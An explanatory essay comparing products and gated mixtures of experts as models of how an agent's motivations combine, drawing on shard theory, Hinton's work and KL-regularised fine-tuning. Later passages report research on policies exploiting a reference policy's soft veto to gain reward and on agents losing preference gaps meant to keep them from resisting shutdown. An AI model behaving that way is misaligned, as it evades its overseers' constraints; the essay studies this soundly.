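# Products and mixtures of experts as models of how an agent's motivations combine

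## Shards, policies and the question of how motivations combine

Products of experts and mixtures of experts are statistical methods for combining several probability distributions into one. They can also model how an agent with several motivations makes a single choice. For example, a small child might want a glass of juice that stands beside a hot stove. The child can grab the glass, ask an adult for it, or stay away. Thirst motivates the child to reach for the glass, and the memory of a burn motivates the child to avoid the stove. Products and mixtures are rival models of how these motivations combine into one action, and they predict different behaviour.

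How motivations combine matters a good deal to shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began in 2022. On their account, the values of a person, or of a neural network that learns from rewards, are a collection of learned influences on decisions, each activated by particular situations. Pope and Turner discuss at length how these influences arise, but they do not commit to a rule for what happens when several are active at once.

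Researchers now stage conflicts of this kind in language models too. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes its conflicts from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges ten values in a circle so that neighbours have compatible goals and opposites have opposed ones. This gives 12 pairs of opposed values, such as power and universalism. By contrast, the child's thirst and caution conflict only because of where the glass is, and moving it to the table would end the conflict. A general rule for combining motivations therefore has to work on what each motivation favours doing in the current situation, which requires a common way of representing what an agent is inclined to do.

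### Policies, logits and the softmax

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has such a notation. A policy takes in a situation and returns a probability for every action available to the agent. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) formally defines the input as the current state and all earlier states and actions. Such a policy can therefore depend on yesterday's burn as well as on what is in view.

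*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network with 3.5 million parameters that looks for cheese in a maze. At each step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and chooses one of five actions: up, right, down, left, or doing nothing.

Networks of this sort usually compute probabilities in two stages. First comes a score for each action, which may be any number, positive or negative. These scores are the logits, or in the words of *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), "the raw outputs of a model before the softmax normalization". The softmax then turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If z(a) is the logit of action a, the probability of a is

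$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z(a)}}{\sum_b e^{z(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the available actions b.

As an invented example, suppose the logits in some maze are 2 for up, 1 for right and 0 for each of the other three actions. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and three ones, which add up to 13.11. Up then has a probability of about 56%, right about 21%, and the others just under 8% each.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding ten to all five logits changes nothing, and an action whose logit is one point higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable. Because the probabilities must sum to one, lowering one action's logit makes all the other actions more probable. If the logit of up falls from 2 to 0, for example, the probability of right rises from 21% to 40%, although its own logit has not changed. An action keeps some probability however low its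 logit is, as long as the logit is finite.

### Shards, contexts and bids

Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events", and *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* quotes this definition in order to make it precise. In a reinforcement event, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A subshard is a component of a shard and can be very simple. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) gives the example of a circuit in a baby's brain that makes the baby reach for any bright red disc in view, because such discs have turned out to be lollipops. A shard's context is whatever input reaches it, including the agent's own internal state, so a dry throat is part of the context, as is the sight of a glass. A bid is a shard's push for or against an action or a plan.

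Bidding is a metaphor, and it can mislead. When the juice-shard "bids" for a plan, it fires in a way that in the past made juice-getting plans more likely to go ahead, and it doesn't need to calculate an offer. Shards can still become elaborate. In Udell's story, crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to trigger the reaching circuit, and the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, which become steps in one sequence. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary of the theory by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, gives a more social example. A friend's smile is the reward, and it strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. This produces a "friendship-shard" that inclines the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

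All this assumes that separate shards exist, which is an empirical question. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes shards as loosely coupled subnetworks of a neural network. Each implements some behaviour that earned reward before, and becomes active to the degree that the present state resembles the states in which that behaviour was rewarded. The shards then compete through something like a softmax. But a network might instead use nearly all its computation for perception, identify what kind of situation it is in, and then produce the one fitting action without any competition between behaviours. Or it could be one large circuit in which every reward adjusts everything a little, in which case there would be no separate motivations to combine.

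The evidence available in 2022 was mixed. A well-studied image-recognition network looked thoroughly intertwined, while researchers had found fairly self-contained circuits for particular tasks in transformers, the networks behind language models. The definition of a shard has not settled since then either. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes grouping the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters and counting each group as the trace of one shard. The paper calls the choices behind this proposal "somewhat-arbitrary" and leaves the experiment to others.

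### A motivation as a distribution over actions

If an agent's motivations are separate parts, the simplest way to make them comparable is to treat each one as a small policy and ask what the child would do if it had only that motivation. A child who was only thirsty would usually grab the glass, sometimes ask for it and hardly ever stay away. A child who was only cautious would stay away or ask, and almost never grab. This gives two distributions over the same three actions, which is what the statistical methods need. Statisticians call a component that supplies such a distribution an expert, whether or not it is particularly wise.

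This translation leaves out a good deal, beginning with planning. Shards in Pope and Turner's theory bid mainly on plans, and one way for a juice-shard to influence a plan is to bring a memory of juice to mind at the right moment. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Quintin Pope distinguishes two ways in which people have values. Their values bias which plans occur to them, and also rank the plans once they compare them. Someone who wonders how to get his mother out of a burning building thinks at once of firefighters. He does not think of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out. A distribution over grabbing, asking and staying away takes those three options as given. A child who never thinks of asking an adult and a child who thinks of it but is too proud both get a low probability of asking, so that probability alone does not distinguish them.

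The model also doesn't represent beliefs separately from motivations. Caution keeps the child from the stove only if the child believes the stove is hot. Once the child learns that it has been off since morning, the cautious distribution shifts towards grabbing, although the child is no less cautious than before. The distribution labelled "caution" therefore reflects both the child's caution and the child's beliefs about the kitchen. Udell allows for two arrangements. Shards may share their feature detectors, the circuits that recognise things, so that they all use one world-model and a single new fact can change every distribution at once. Or a shard may have its own detectors, and so its own way of categorising the world, which guides behaviour only after that shard has become active. In the second arrangement, thirst might have no representation of the stove.

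Strength of feeling is the hardest loss to repair. The three probabilities add up to one whether the child is slightly thirsty or desperate. Giving a stronger motivation a more lopsided distribution is sometimes right, but lopsidedness measures how clearly a motivation favours one act over another, not how much the choice matters to the person. A child may always want the blue cup but give it up without complaint. Modellers therefore tend to add a separate number for strength.

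*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* does this with two imaginary shards, one that likes doughnuts and one that likes being thin. With a doughnut in the room the doughnut shard has 10 units of bidding power against 1; in front of a mirror the ratio is reversed. Even this small model runs into trouble when cues pile up. A doughnut in the next room is worth 5 units by itself, and with another doughnut in the same room as the agent the two cues might add up to 15 or multiply to 50. The author leaves it to experiment to decide. (This concerns how cues set the strength of one shard. How several shards then produce one action is a further matter.)

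Shabadi and Mallik have built a system in which the strength of each motivation determines which one controls the agent. In one of their test environments, a robot carries food to cats that wander about a shelter and may leave before it arrives. Every waiting cat has its own policy, and at fixed intervals each policy submits an action and a whole-number bid. The robot follows the highest bidder until the next round. Because each policy serves only one cat, it might learn to overbid, so during training Shabadi and Mallik penalize each policy in proportion to its bid. They also found that if the maximum bid is too small, the bids cannot reflect how urgent each cat's need is, and control becomes close to random. To put the strengths on a common scale, they had to design incentives against overbidding. It is not obvious whether anything in a brain, or in an ordinary trained network, does a similar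 job for its motivations.

### Two candidate rules

Suppose thirst and caution have each supplied a distribution. Under a product of experts, the agent multiplies the probabilities that the motivations give to each action, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. An action therefore needs some support from every motivation. Even if thirst gives grabbing a high probability, the product will be close to zero if caution gives it almost none. The child will most likely ask an adult instead, because both motivations give that action a reasonable probability.

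In a gated mixture of experts, a component called the gate uses the context to give each motivation a share of control, and the agent averages the motivations' distributions, weighted by those shares. This is equivalent to drawing one motivation at random, with probability equal to its share, and letting it alone determine the choice. A child under this rule may well grab the glass on some occasions and keep away from it on others, depending on how thirsty the child is and how plainly the stove is glowing.

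Engineers who build an agent from several policies face a similar choice. The robot's auction resembles a gate that gives one policy full control at a time. An older scheme, which Shabadi and Mallik trace to Russell and Zimdars in 2003, adds up the values that all the components assign to each action, which is closer to a product. The auction did substantially better than a single policy trained on all the objectives together, which favours keeping objectives separate. But the auction was not compared with a product, so this result does not help to choose between the two rules.

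For a motivation such as caution, the choice of rule makes a large difference when caution counts against an action but the context has given control to another motivation. If the child has no sign that the stove is hot, caution does not count against grabbing, and neither rule protects the child. The rules differ if the child knows the stove is hot but is so thirsty that thirst has nearly all the weight. In a mixture, caution then has almost no effect, however strongly it counts against grabbing. In a product, caution keeps its full effect in every decision, so the child will not grab if caution counts against it strongly enough.

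Descriptions of shard theory have features of both products and mixtures of experts. Udell describes a person who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming an egotist there. The person's other shards steer away from that future "while they still have a veto", as one would expect from a product. He also describes a drinker who carefully avoids bars, until an alcohol-related cue appears and the alcoholic shard ends up "taking over". This is closer to what one would expect from a mixture's gate.

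Whether shards combine as a mixture or a product also matters in practice to Udell. He hopes that training could give an AI system a few shards of human value among many alien ones, and that these few would bargain on humanity's behalf for some part of what the system goes on to pursue. If shards combine as a mixture, a minority with a small share of control determines a small share of decisions, and the alien shards determine the rest. The same minority might be able to block the actions it most strongly opposes if shards combine as a product, but every alien shard would then have the same power.

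## Products of experts and the veto

A product lets a minority of motivations block an action because one very small factor can outweigh several large ones. The name comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's paper *Products of Experts* (1999). His *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002) develops the method further. As Hinton acknowledges, statisticians had long combined opinions by averaging log probabilities, but they mostly treated the experts as fixed and looked for the best weights. Hinton trained the experts together so that each could make up for what the others missed.

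### Multiplying and rescaling

Let $f_m(a)$ be the probability that expert m gives to action a in the present situation. The product of experts is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\prod_m f_m(a)}{\sum_b \prod_m f_m(b)}$$

The denominator, called the normaliser, is the sum of the products for all the actions. Here is the calculation for the thirsty child beside the stove, using invented numbers.

| Action | Thirst | Caution | Thirst × caution | Rescaled |
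|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the glass | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 5% |
| Ask an adult | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.1000 | 73% |
| Stay away | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.0295 | 22% |

Asking is the favourite of neither motivation, yet it ends up with 73%, far more than either gives it alone.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a product of experts adds log-probabilities. If each motivation's distribution is a softmax of logits, the combined policy is the softmax of the summed logits.

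Hinton also describes a way to sample from a product by drawing an action at random from each expert's own distribution, accepting the action if all the draws match, and redrawing from every expert if they don't. The draws for thirst and caution would match in about 14% of rounds (the sum of the third column of numbers), and in 73% of those rounds the matching action would be asking. Hinton recommends the procedure for understanding products rather than for using them, because draws from many experts would almost never all match.

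### One constraint per expert

Hinton was trying to model data with many dimensions, such as images. He estimates that it takes about 35 numbers to specify the shape, pose, expression and lighting of a face. A mixture can never be sharper than the components it averages, and components broad enough to cover all faces between them are too broad to specify any one face precisely. In a product, each expert can instead enforce a single constraint and leave everything else unconstrained. For English sentences, one expert might enforce agreement between tenses and another agreement in number between subject and verb. Each would give substantial probability to different kinds of nonsense, but only sentences that satisfy both constraints would have a high probability in the product.

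The gain in sharpness is easy to calculate for Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The logarithm of a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Adding M such terms with the same variance multiplies the coefficient of x² by M, so the product is a Gaussian with variance σ²/M. Four experts that each locate a target with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres jointly locate it with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres.

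A small experiment in the 2002 paper shows a limit of this design. Hinton fitted 15 experts to clusters of points on a grid with one position empty. Most experts learned a long, narrow band, and each cluster lay where two bands crossed. When he generated new points from the fitted model, some fell in the empty position, because two bands crossed there as well. An agent built this way can fail to rule out harmful combinations for the same reason. If one motivation allows running and another allows carrying scissors, their product allows running with scissors unless some further motivation counts against the combination.

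### Hard and soft vetoes

If caution gives grabbing a probability of exactly zero, the product for grabbing is also zero, however many other motivations favour it and however strongly. This is a hard veto. Hinton (2013) uses the same word in his lecture slides *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, where any expert can veto a point by giving it a density of zero.

Hard vetoes can together rule out every action. If caution gave grabbing zero probability and thirst gave zero probability to both asking and staying away, every product would be zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so it would not define a policy for the child.

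A low probability that is not zero gives a soft veto, which enough support can outweigh. To see how much, compare two actions. The normaliser cancels, leaving

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \prod_m \frac{f_m(a)}{f_m(b)}$$

Each expert thus multiplies the odds between two actions by its own factor. Caution favours asking over grabbing by 40 to one, and thirst favours grabbing over asking by 2.8 to one, so together they favour asking by about 14 to one. Grabbing would become equally likely only if the other motivations together favoured it by 40 to one. Three motivations as strong as thirst would favour it by only 22 to one, but four would favour it by 61 to one and overturn the veto.

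The support needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds. If caution favoured asking by a million to one, 14 motivations like thirst would still overcome it. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many motivations an agent has and how often they favour the same action. A motivation that works through a softmax with finite logits has only soft vetoes.

### How an expert abstains

Most motivations have no bearing on most choices, and an expert abstains from a choice by supplying a uniform distribution. The child may love dinosaurs, for example, but this favours neither grabbing the glass nor leaving it alone, so the natural distribution gives each of the three actions a probability of one third. Multiplying by it divides all three products, and therefore the normaliser, by three, so the policy doesn't change.

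Experts could abstain in the method from the start. One of Hinton's models, a restricted Boltzmann machine, has a layer of visible units for the pixels of an image and a layer of hidden units, each of which acts as an expert. A hidden unit that is on makes some pixels more likely to be on and others less likely. When the unit is off, it has no influence, because it gives every pixel an equal chance of being on or off. In a network of 500 hidden units that Hinton trained on handwritten digits, about a third were on for any given image.

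However, an expert cannot oppose every action, because counting against one means favouring the others. A child who dislikes all three options equally affects the product no differently from a child with no preference.

### Overconfidence, double counting and the normaliser

An expert can abstain only if its distribution is flat where it has no relevant information. A child with a burnt hand might come to avoid every kitchen appliance and give almost no probability to opening the refrigerator. The product would then keep the child from fetching the milk, even if every other motivation favoured it. Hinton warns against overconfident experts in his slides for this reason. Vague experts do much less harm, because many vague distributions can still multiply into a sharp one.

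Products also count correlated experts twice. Suppose the child fears the stove because of a remembered burn and a parent's warnings, but the parent only began warning because of that burn. If each source supplies the cautious distribution from the table, the probability of grabbing drops from 5% to about 0.1%, although the stove is no more dangerous than before. When experts estimate a fact, this is clearly an error, because the same evidence is counted twice. It is less clear that this is an error when the experts are motivations. Someone who refuses a bribe out of both honesty and fear of prison may well be firmer than someone with only one of these motives, even if both motives came from the same upbringing.

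The normaliser can also be hard to compute. It is easy for three actions, but shards bid mainly on plans, and the number of plans grows quickly with their length. With five possible moves at each step, a maze has about 95 trillion plans of 20 steps, and the normaliser has a term for each. An agent can compare two given plans without the normaliser, because it cancels from the odds. But the agent needs the normaliser, or a method that avoids computing it, to find the exact probability of a plan or to sample plans with the right frequencies.

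Hinton also had to avoid computing the normaliser during training. His method, contrastive divergence, starts from a real example, lets the model distort it slightly, and then adjusts the experts to make the example more probable and the distorted version less probable. He used it to train one product for each handwritten digit. Comparing the products' scores, without computing a normaliser, gave an error rate of 1.1%, against 5.1% for a simple method that looks for the most similar training image. However, he chose his network designs by their performance on the test images, and he says that this biases the result.

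### Exponents and floors

A common remedy for double counting is to raise each expert's probabilities to a power before multiplying:

$$\pi(a) \propto \prod_m f_m(a)^{w_m}$$

If two experts are identical, raising each distribution to the power of one half and multiplying them gives the distribution of a single expert. Hinton recommends fractional exponents for combining experts that learned separately. When the exponents sum to one, the normalized product is a logarithmic opinion pool, an older method that he credits to statisticians.

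The pool comes with a guarantee, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is zero if the two are identical, and infinite if p gives any probability to something that q rules out. The divergence of the true distribution from the pool is never greater than the weighted average of its divergences from the individual experts. The gap between the pool's divergence and that average grows as the experts differ more.

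Exponents that sum to one also weaken every soft veto. If thirst and caution each have an exponent of one half, the child grabs the glass 15% of the time instead of 5%. A hard veto survives, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Hinton himself preferred to fix all the exponents at one and let joint training determine how sharp each expert should be. (Exponents that vary with the context are another matter, since they let the situation decide how much each motivation counts.)

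Mixing every expert with a uniform distribution is a more direct protection against overconfidence. For K actions and a small number λ, the expert's probabilities become

$$\tilde f(a) = (1-\lambda)\, f(a) + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

With three actions and λ = 0.03, every expert gives each action a probability between 0.01 and 0.98. A single expert can therefore shift the odds between two actions by a factor of at most 98. This replaces hard vetoes with soft ones of limited strength, so conflicting vetoes can no longer leave the agent without a policy.

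Many of Hinton's experts mixed a Gaussian with a uniform distribution. This changes how distant experts combine. Two pure Gaussians of equal width centred on 0 and 100 multiply into one centred on 50, even if both make 50 very unlikely. If each is mixed with a uniform distribution, the product can keep separate peaks at 0 and 100. When Hinton fitted 40 such experts to small images that each contained one edge, about half of them were likely to use their Gaussian for any given image. The others defaulted to the uniform distribution and so had effectively no influence on the result.

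A drawback of the floor is that it limits justified vetoes as much as mistaken ones. If caution is keeping the child away from a pan of burning oil, a ratio of 98 to one may be far too small.

### A reference policy as an expert

Language models provide a widely used product of two experts. Developers often fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, and to keep it from drifting too far they penalise its divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. Write r(y) for the reward of a response y, π₀ for the reference policy and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

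$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that does this best:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here Z is the normaliser. In terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so π = π* maximises the objective.

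The optimal policy is therefore a product of two experts, the reference policy and exponentiated reward. The reward factors don't sum to one, but Hinton notes that an expert's values need only be positive. A smaller β gives reward more influence. If the reference policy makes one response a thousand times as probable as another, the less probable response needs a reward about 6.9β higher to become equally probable under the optimal policy.

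These two experts have unequal veto power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the reference policy gives a response zero probability, any policy that can produce it incurs an infinite penalty, which no reward can offset. For problems that a model either solves or fails, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) concludes that if the reference policy has no chance of success, the optimal policy is the reference policy itself, so training changes nothing.

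A finite reward, by contrast, has only a soft veto. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too. To stop a chatbot from ever cursing, Korbak and colleagues instead suggest an expert that multiplies the probability of any text containing a curse by zero and the probability of any other text by one.

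The reference policy has a hard veto because of the order of the two distributions in the penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that if developers used KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead, actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability would incur only a finite penalty.

Training only approximates the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same product for rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks of correctness, but notes that practical algorithms optimise substitutes for the exact objective. Because language models end in a softmax, their reference policies also give every output a probability above zero.

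*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far reinforcement learning takes reasoning models, in practice, beyond what their reference policies can already do. It compared models before and after training with automatic checks, sampling up to thousands of answers to each question. On one hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per question both versions solved every question. Across the six main comparisons, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones the original model hadn't. Reward had mostly amplified what the reference policy already did occasionally, as one would expect from a product of experts.

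One trained model solved 48 questions that its reference policy never solved, but failed on 175 that the reference policy did solve. Under the exact product formula, a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the chance of success on a question can only rise. The trained networks must therefore differ from the ideal product.

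A reference policy's veto is also least dependable in unfamiliar situations, where it may be too strong or too weak. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policies came from demonstrations. Away from the demonstrated states, the policies' variance collapsed towards zero, even though they had no basis for confidence there. The penalty for departing from them then became enormous, which made learning slow and unstable. Reference policies that grew less certain away from the demonstrations fixed the problem.

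Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, worry about the opposite case. Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, and the reference policy is a model trained to predict this person. In a new situation, it is uncertain what the person would do, so a sensible predictor might give pressing the button a 1% chance. The model thus turns the person's hard veto into a soft one, which a high enough reward can override. Cohen and colleagues prove that after some simple but unprecedented event, a policy can collect nearly the maximum reward while staying close to an ideal predictor of this kind, whatever the person would have done.

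Their proof concerns idealised predictors that nobody can build. They also fine-tuned a language model and found that it exploited the fact that the reference model rarely rules out simple behaviours. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose a reference policy that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody can yet compute one exactly.

### Committees that need unanimity

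In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth reaches the veto without using probabilities. He describes someone who won't swap a mushroom pizza for pepperoni, or a pepperoni pizza for mushroom. An indifferent person would be willing to make either swap for free, so this person isn't indifferent. Economists call such preferences incomplete, and a utility function, which assigns each pizza a number, can't represent them.

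A committee whose members can each veto a change may keep whichever of two options it already has. For example, one member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other only about getting mushrooms, and the committee changes pizza only if neither member ends up worse off. If it has a pizza with just one of these toppings, one member will object to swapping it for a pizza with just the other. Both will still accept a pizza with both toppings. Wentworth argues that any consistent (that is, non-circular) preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by such a committee. Each option gets one score per member, and the committee prefers B to A exactly when B scores at least as high for every member and higher for at least one. The smallest number of members needed to represent the preferences this way is called their order dimension, which is two for the pizzas.

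A committee member's objection works like a zero in a product, except that nobody can veto the present state. The committee therefore always has an option left, even with hard vetoes, but its rule favours the status quo in a way that an ordinary product does not. In the thirsty child's product, staying away from the stove is just one more action, and thirst counts heavily against it. Under the committee's rule, a child already standing back from the stove would stay there whenever each alternative drew an objection from at least one motivation.

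Wentworth takes the idea as support for the view that people contain many negotiating subagents. But his result concerns choices, and an agent may choose as a committee would without containing subagents. Unanimity also seems too strict for people, who often act against some of their own wishes. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggests that only some subagents need to be strong enough to block a given decision, which is close to a soft veto.

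Four years later John Wentworth changed his mind about whether such a committee is stable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and his co-author David are the committee's two members, who share a pizza and get random offers to exchange it. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, so he blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, so he blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but because of their vetoes they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni if someone offers that exchange directly.

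John and David can do better by signing a contract in advance. With some probability John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and with some other probability David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then have mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. The same argument applies to any committee that prefers B to A but has no preference between a third option C and either A or B. Such a committee can always gain by giving up vetoes in this way, and when no such gains remain, it chooses as a single agent with one utility function would.

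The conclusion matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build systems that would not resist being shut down. If an agent gains by completing its preferences, it may not keep the gaps that the proposal relies on. But *Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as a sketch and lists its weak points. The members ignore future offers when they trade, yet they plan ahead when they sign the contract. The value of a pizza may also change as the remaining offers run out. And members who expect different offers may not find a pair of probabilities that suits them both.

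A contract also needs members that can make and keep one, and a shard as simple as a reflex for reaching towards red discs probably can't. But the vetoes might disappear without an agreement. Wentworth and his co-author suggest that a designer, evolution or neural network training could adjust the members' preferences beforehand, in which case the shards would need no foresight.

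## Gated mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts averages its experts' distributions instead of multiplying them, and a gate sets how much each expert counts in a given context. Hinton also helped develop this method, eight years before his first paper on products. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues wanted to train one system on several different tasks. A single network tends to learn such tasks slowly and do poorly on new cases, because changes that help with one task interfere with the others. Jacobs and colleagues therefore divided the cases among several small networks, the experts, so that a mistake on one case would change only the gate and the few experts responsible.

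### The gate and the mixture formula

In this architecture every expert receives the input and computes a complete answer. The gate is a further network, which usually receives the same input and computes a score $x_m$ for each expert m. A softmax turns these scores into weights $g_m$ that sum to one, just as it turns logits into probabilities. If each expert supplies a distribution over actions, the mixture is

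$$\pi(a) = \sum_m g_m f_m(a)$$

Both the weights and the experts' distributions can change with the context. Suppose the thirsty child's gate gives thirst a weight of 0.9 and caution a weight of 0.1, and the two motivations have the same distributions as before. Grabbing the glass then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 63%. Asking an adult gets 27% and staying away 10%. (Some layers in today's language models are also called mixtures of experts, but they add up vectors, not distributions.)

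### Cooperation and competition

Nothing in the formula makes the experts differ from one another. Whether they specialise depends on the error that training tries to reduce. Earlier systems compared the target with a blend of the experts' outputs. If the target is a number d and expert m's output is $o_m$, the blended error is

$$E = \Big(d - \sum_m g_m o_m\Big)^2$$

Suppose two experts have equal weights and the target is 3. Expert A outputs 4.5 and expert B outputs 0, so the blend is 2.25. Because the blend is too low, training pushes both outputs up, which moves A, already too high, further from the target. As Hinton explains in his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, each expert in such a system is trained to compensate for the combined error of all the others. Jacobs and colleagues describe these experts as cooperating. When one changes, the others have to readjust, and the system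 tends to use many experts for every case.

Their alternative was to calculate the error as if the gate picked a single expert at random:

$$E = \sum_m g_m (d - o_m)^2$$

Each expert now has to produce the whole answer on its own. Training moves A down and B up towards 3, and changing one expert never reverses the direction the other should move. The gate's weight shifts towards any expert whose error is below the weighted average, so the experts compete for weight. Here the squared errors are 2.25 for A and 9 for B, with an average of about 5.6, so A gains weight.

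### Crediting the expert that best explains a case

This competitive error has a drawback early in training, when the weights are still roughly equal. The push on an expert is proportional to its distance from the target, so the expert that fits best changes most slowly. Jacobs and colleagues got better results from a likelihood. They treated each output as the centre of a Gaussian with a variance of one, and took the negative logarithm of the probability that the mixture gives to the target. Leaving out a constant, this is

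$$E = -\log \sum_m g_m\, e^{-(d-o_m)^2/2}$$

The push on expert m is now $h_m(d-o_m)$, where

$$h_m = \frac{g_m\, e^{-(d-o_m)^2/2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-(d-o_j)^2/2}}$$

The quantity $h_m$ is expert $m$'s share of the credit for this case. By Bayes' rule, it is the probability that expert $m$ produced the target, given the target, whereas $g_m$ is that probability before the target is known.

For the two experts above, the calculation goes as follows. A misses by 1.5, so its exponential is about 0.325. B misses by 3, and its exponential is about 0.011. Because the weights are equal they cancel, and A gets 0.325/(0.325 + 0.011), or 97% of the credit. B gets 3%. The three kinds of error thus push the outputs in quite different ways:

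| Error | Push on A (output 4.5) | Push on B (output 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended output | up 0.75 | up 0.75 |
| Each expert separately | down 1.5 | up 3 |
| Likelihood | down 1.45 | up 0.10 |

If training moved the outputs by the full amount of the likelihood's push, A would go to 3.05 and B to 0.10. The gate changes at the same time. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* (1991), show that the push on each of the gate's scores is the expert's credit minus its present weight. That is +0.47 for A and −0.47 for B. If both scores started at zero, A's weight would rise from 50% to 72%, and on the next pass through the same case A would get 99% of the credit. (A real network changes its outputs only indirectly, by adjusting its parameters, and usually in much smaller steps.)

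B has hardly changed, so it can still specialise in other cases. But an early lead tends to grow, because the expert with more credit gets more training and more weight.

### What the experts learned

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 75 men, women and children, who said words such as "heed" and "hid". Each system had to identify which of four vowels was spoken, using the first two resonant frequencies of the speaker's vocal tract. The vowels formed two pairs, and the frequencies overlapped within each pair. Each expert could only draw one straight line between classes. The researchers compared the method with ordinary networks that had roughly as many parameters. They trained every system on 50 speakers until it reached the same average error, then tested it on the other 25, with 25 runs per system.

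| System | Correct on new speakers | Average passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 4 experts | 90% | 1,124 |
| Mixture of 8 experts | 90% | 1,083 |
| Ordinary network, 6 hidden units | 90% | 2,209 |
| Ordinary network, 12 hidden units | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures learned about twice as fast but were no more accurate. In one run with eight experts, all of them started with equal weights and moved towards the same compromise, a single line to separate the vowels in both pairs. Then some experts began to receive more error from one pair than from the other, and they diverged. One came to separate the vowels of "heed" and "hid", and two others shared the slightly curved boundary between the remaining pair. The other five had practically no weight for any input. In every run, only two or three experts stayed in use.

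The experts' specialisations depend heavily on the gate's input. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, extended the task to ten vowels. When both the gate and the experts received only the two frequencies, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position. One expert, for example, always handled all four front vowels. When the gate instead received the speaker's identity, while the experts still received only the frequencies, the experts divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and none of the children, while another handled 87% of the children and none of the men.

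This change reduced training error from 13.9% to 4.6%, even though the experts themselves received no new information. An ordinary network with the speaker's identity as an extra input had an error rate of 6.2%. The improvement also extended to new speakers. Nowlan and Hinton used three recordings of each new speaker to choose an expert, which then misclassified 6.4% of the remaining recordings.

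A gated mixture can also divide work among its experts according to a property that is not in the gate's input. Jacobs and Jordan trained six experts to move a simulated robot arm with different loads. The gate received only a label for each load, such as A or B, and not its mass, but the system still learned to use different experts for light, medium and heavy loads.

If these results extend to motivations, the same child could develop quite different ones depending on the gate's input. The experts might specialize in thirsty and tired moments if the gate receives only signals from the body, or in the kitchen and the garden if it receives only what the child sees. The analogy is limited because every case in these experiments had a correct answer, while a choice between thirst and caution often has none.

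### Trees of gates

A system can also have more than one gate. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) arranges gates in a tree. The top gate divides the weight among branches, and a gate in each branch divides that branch's share further. An expert's final weight is the product of the weights on the path to it. For the child, the top gate might divide the weight between a kitchen branch and a garden branch, and a lower gate might divide the kitchen branch's share between thirst and caution.

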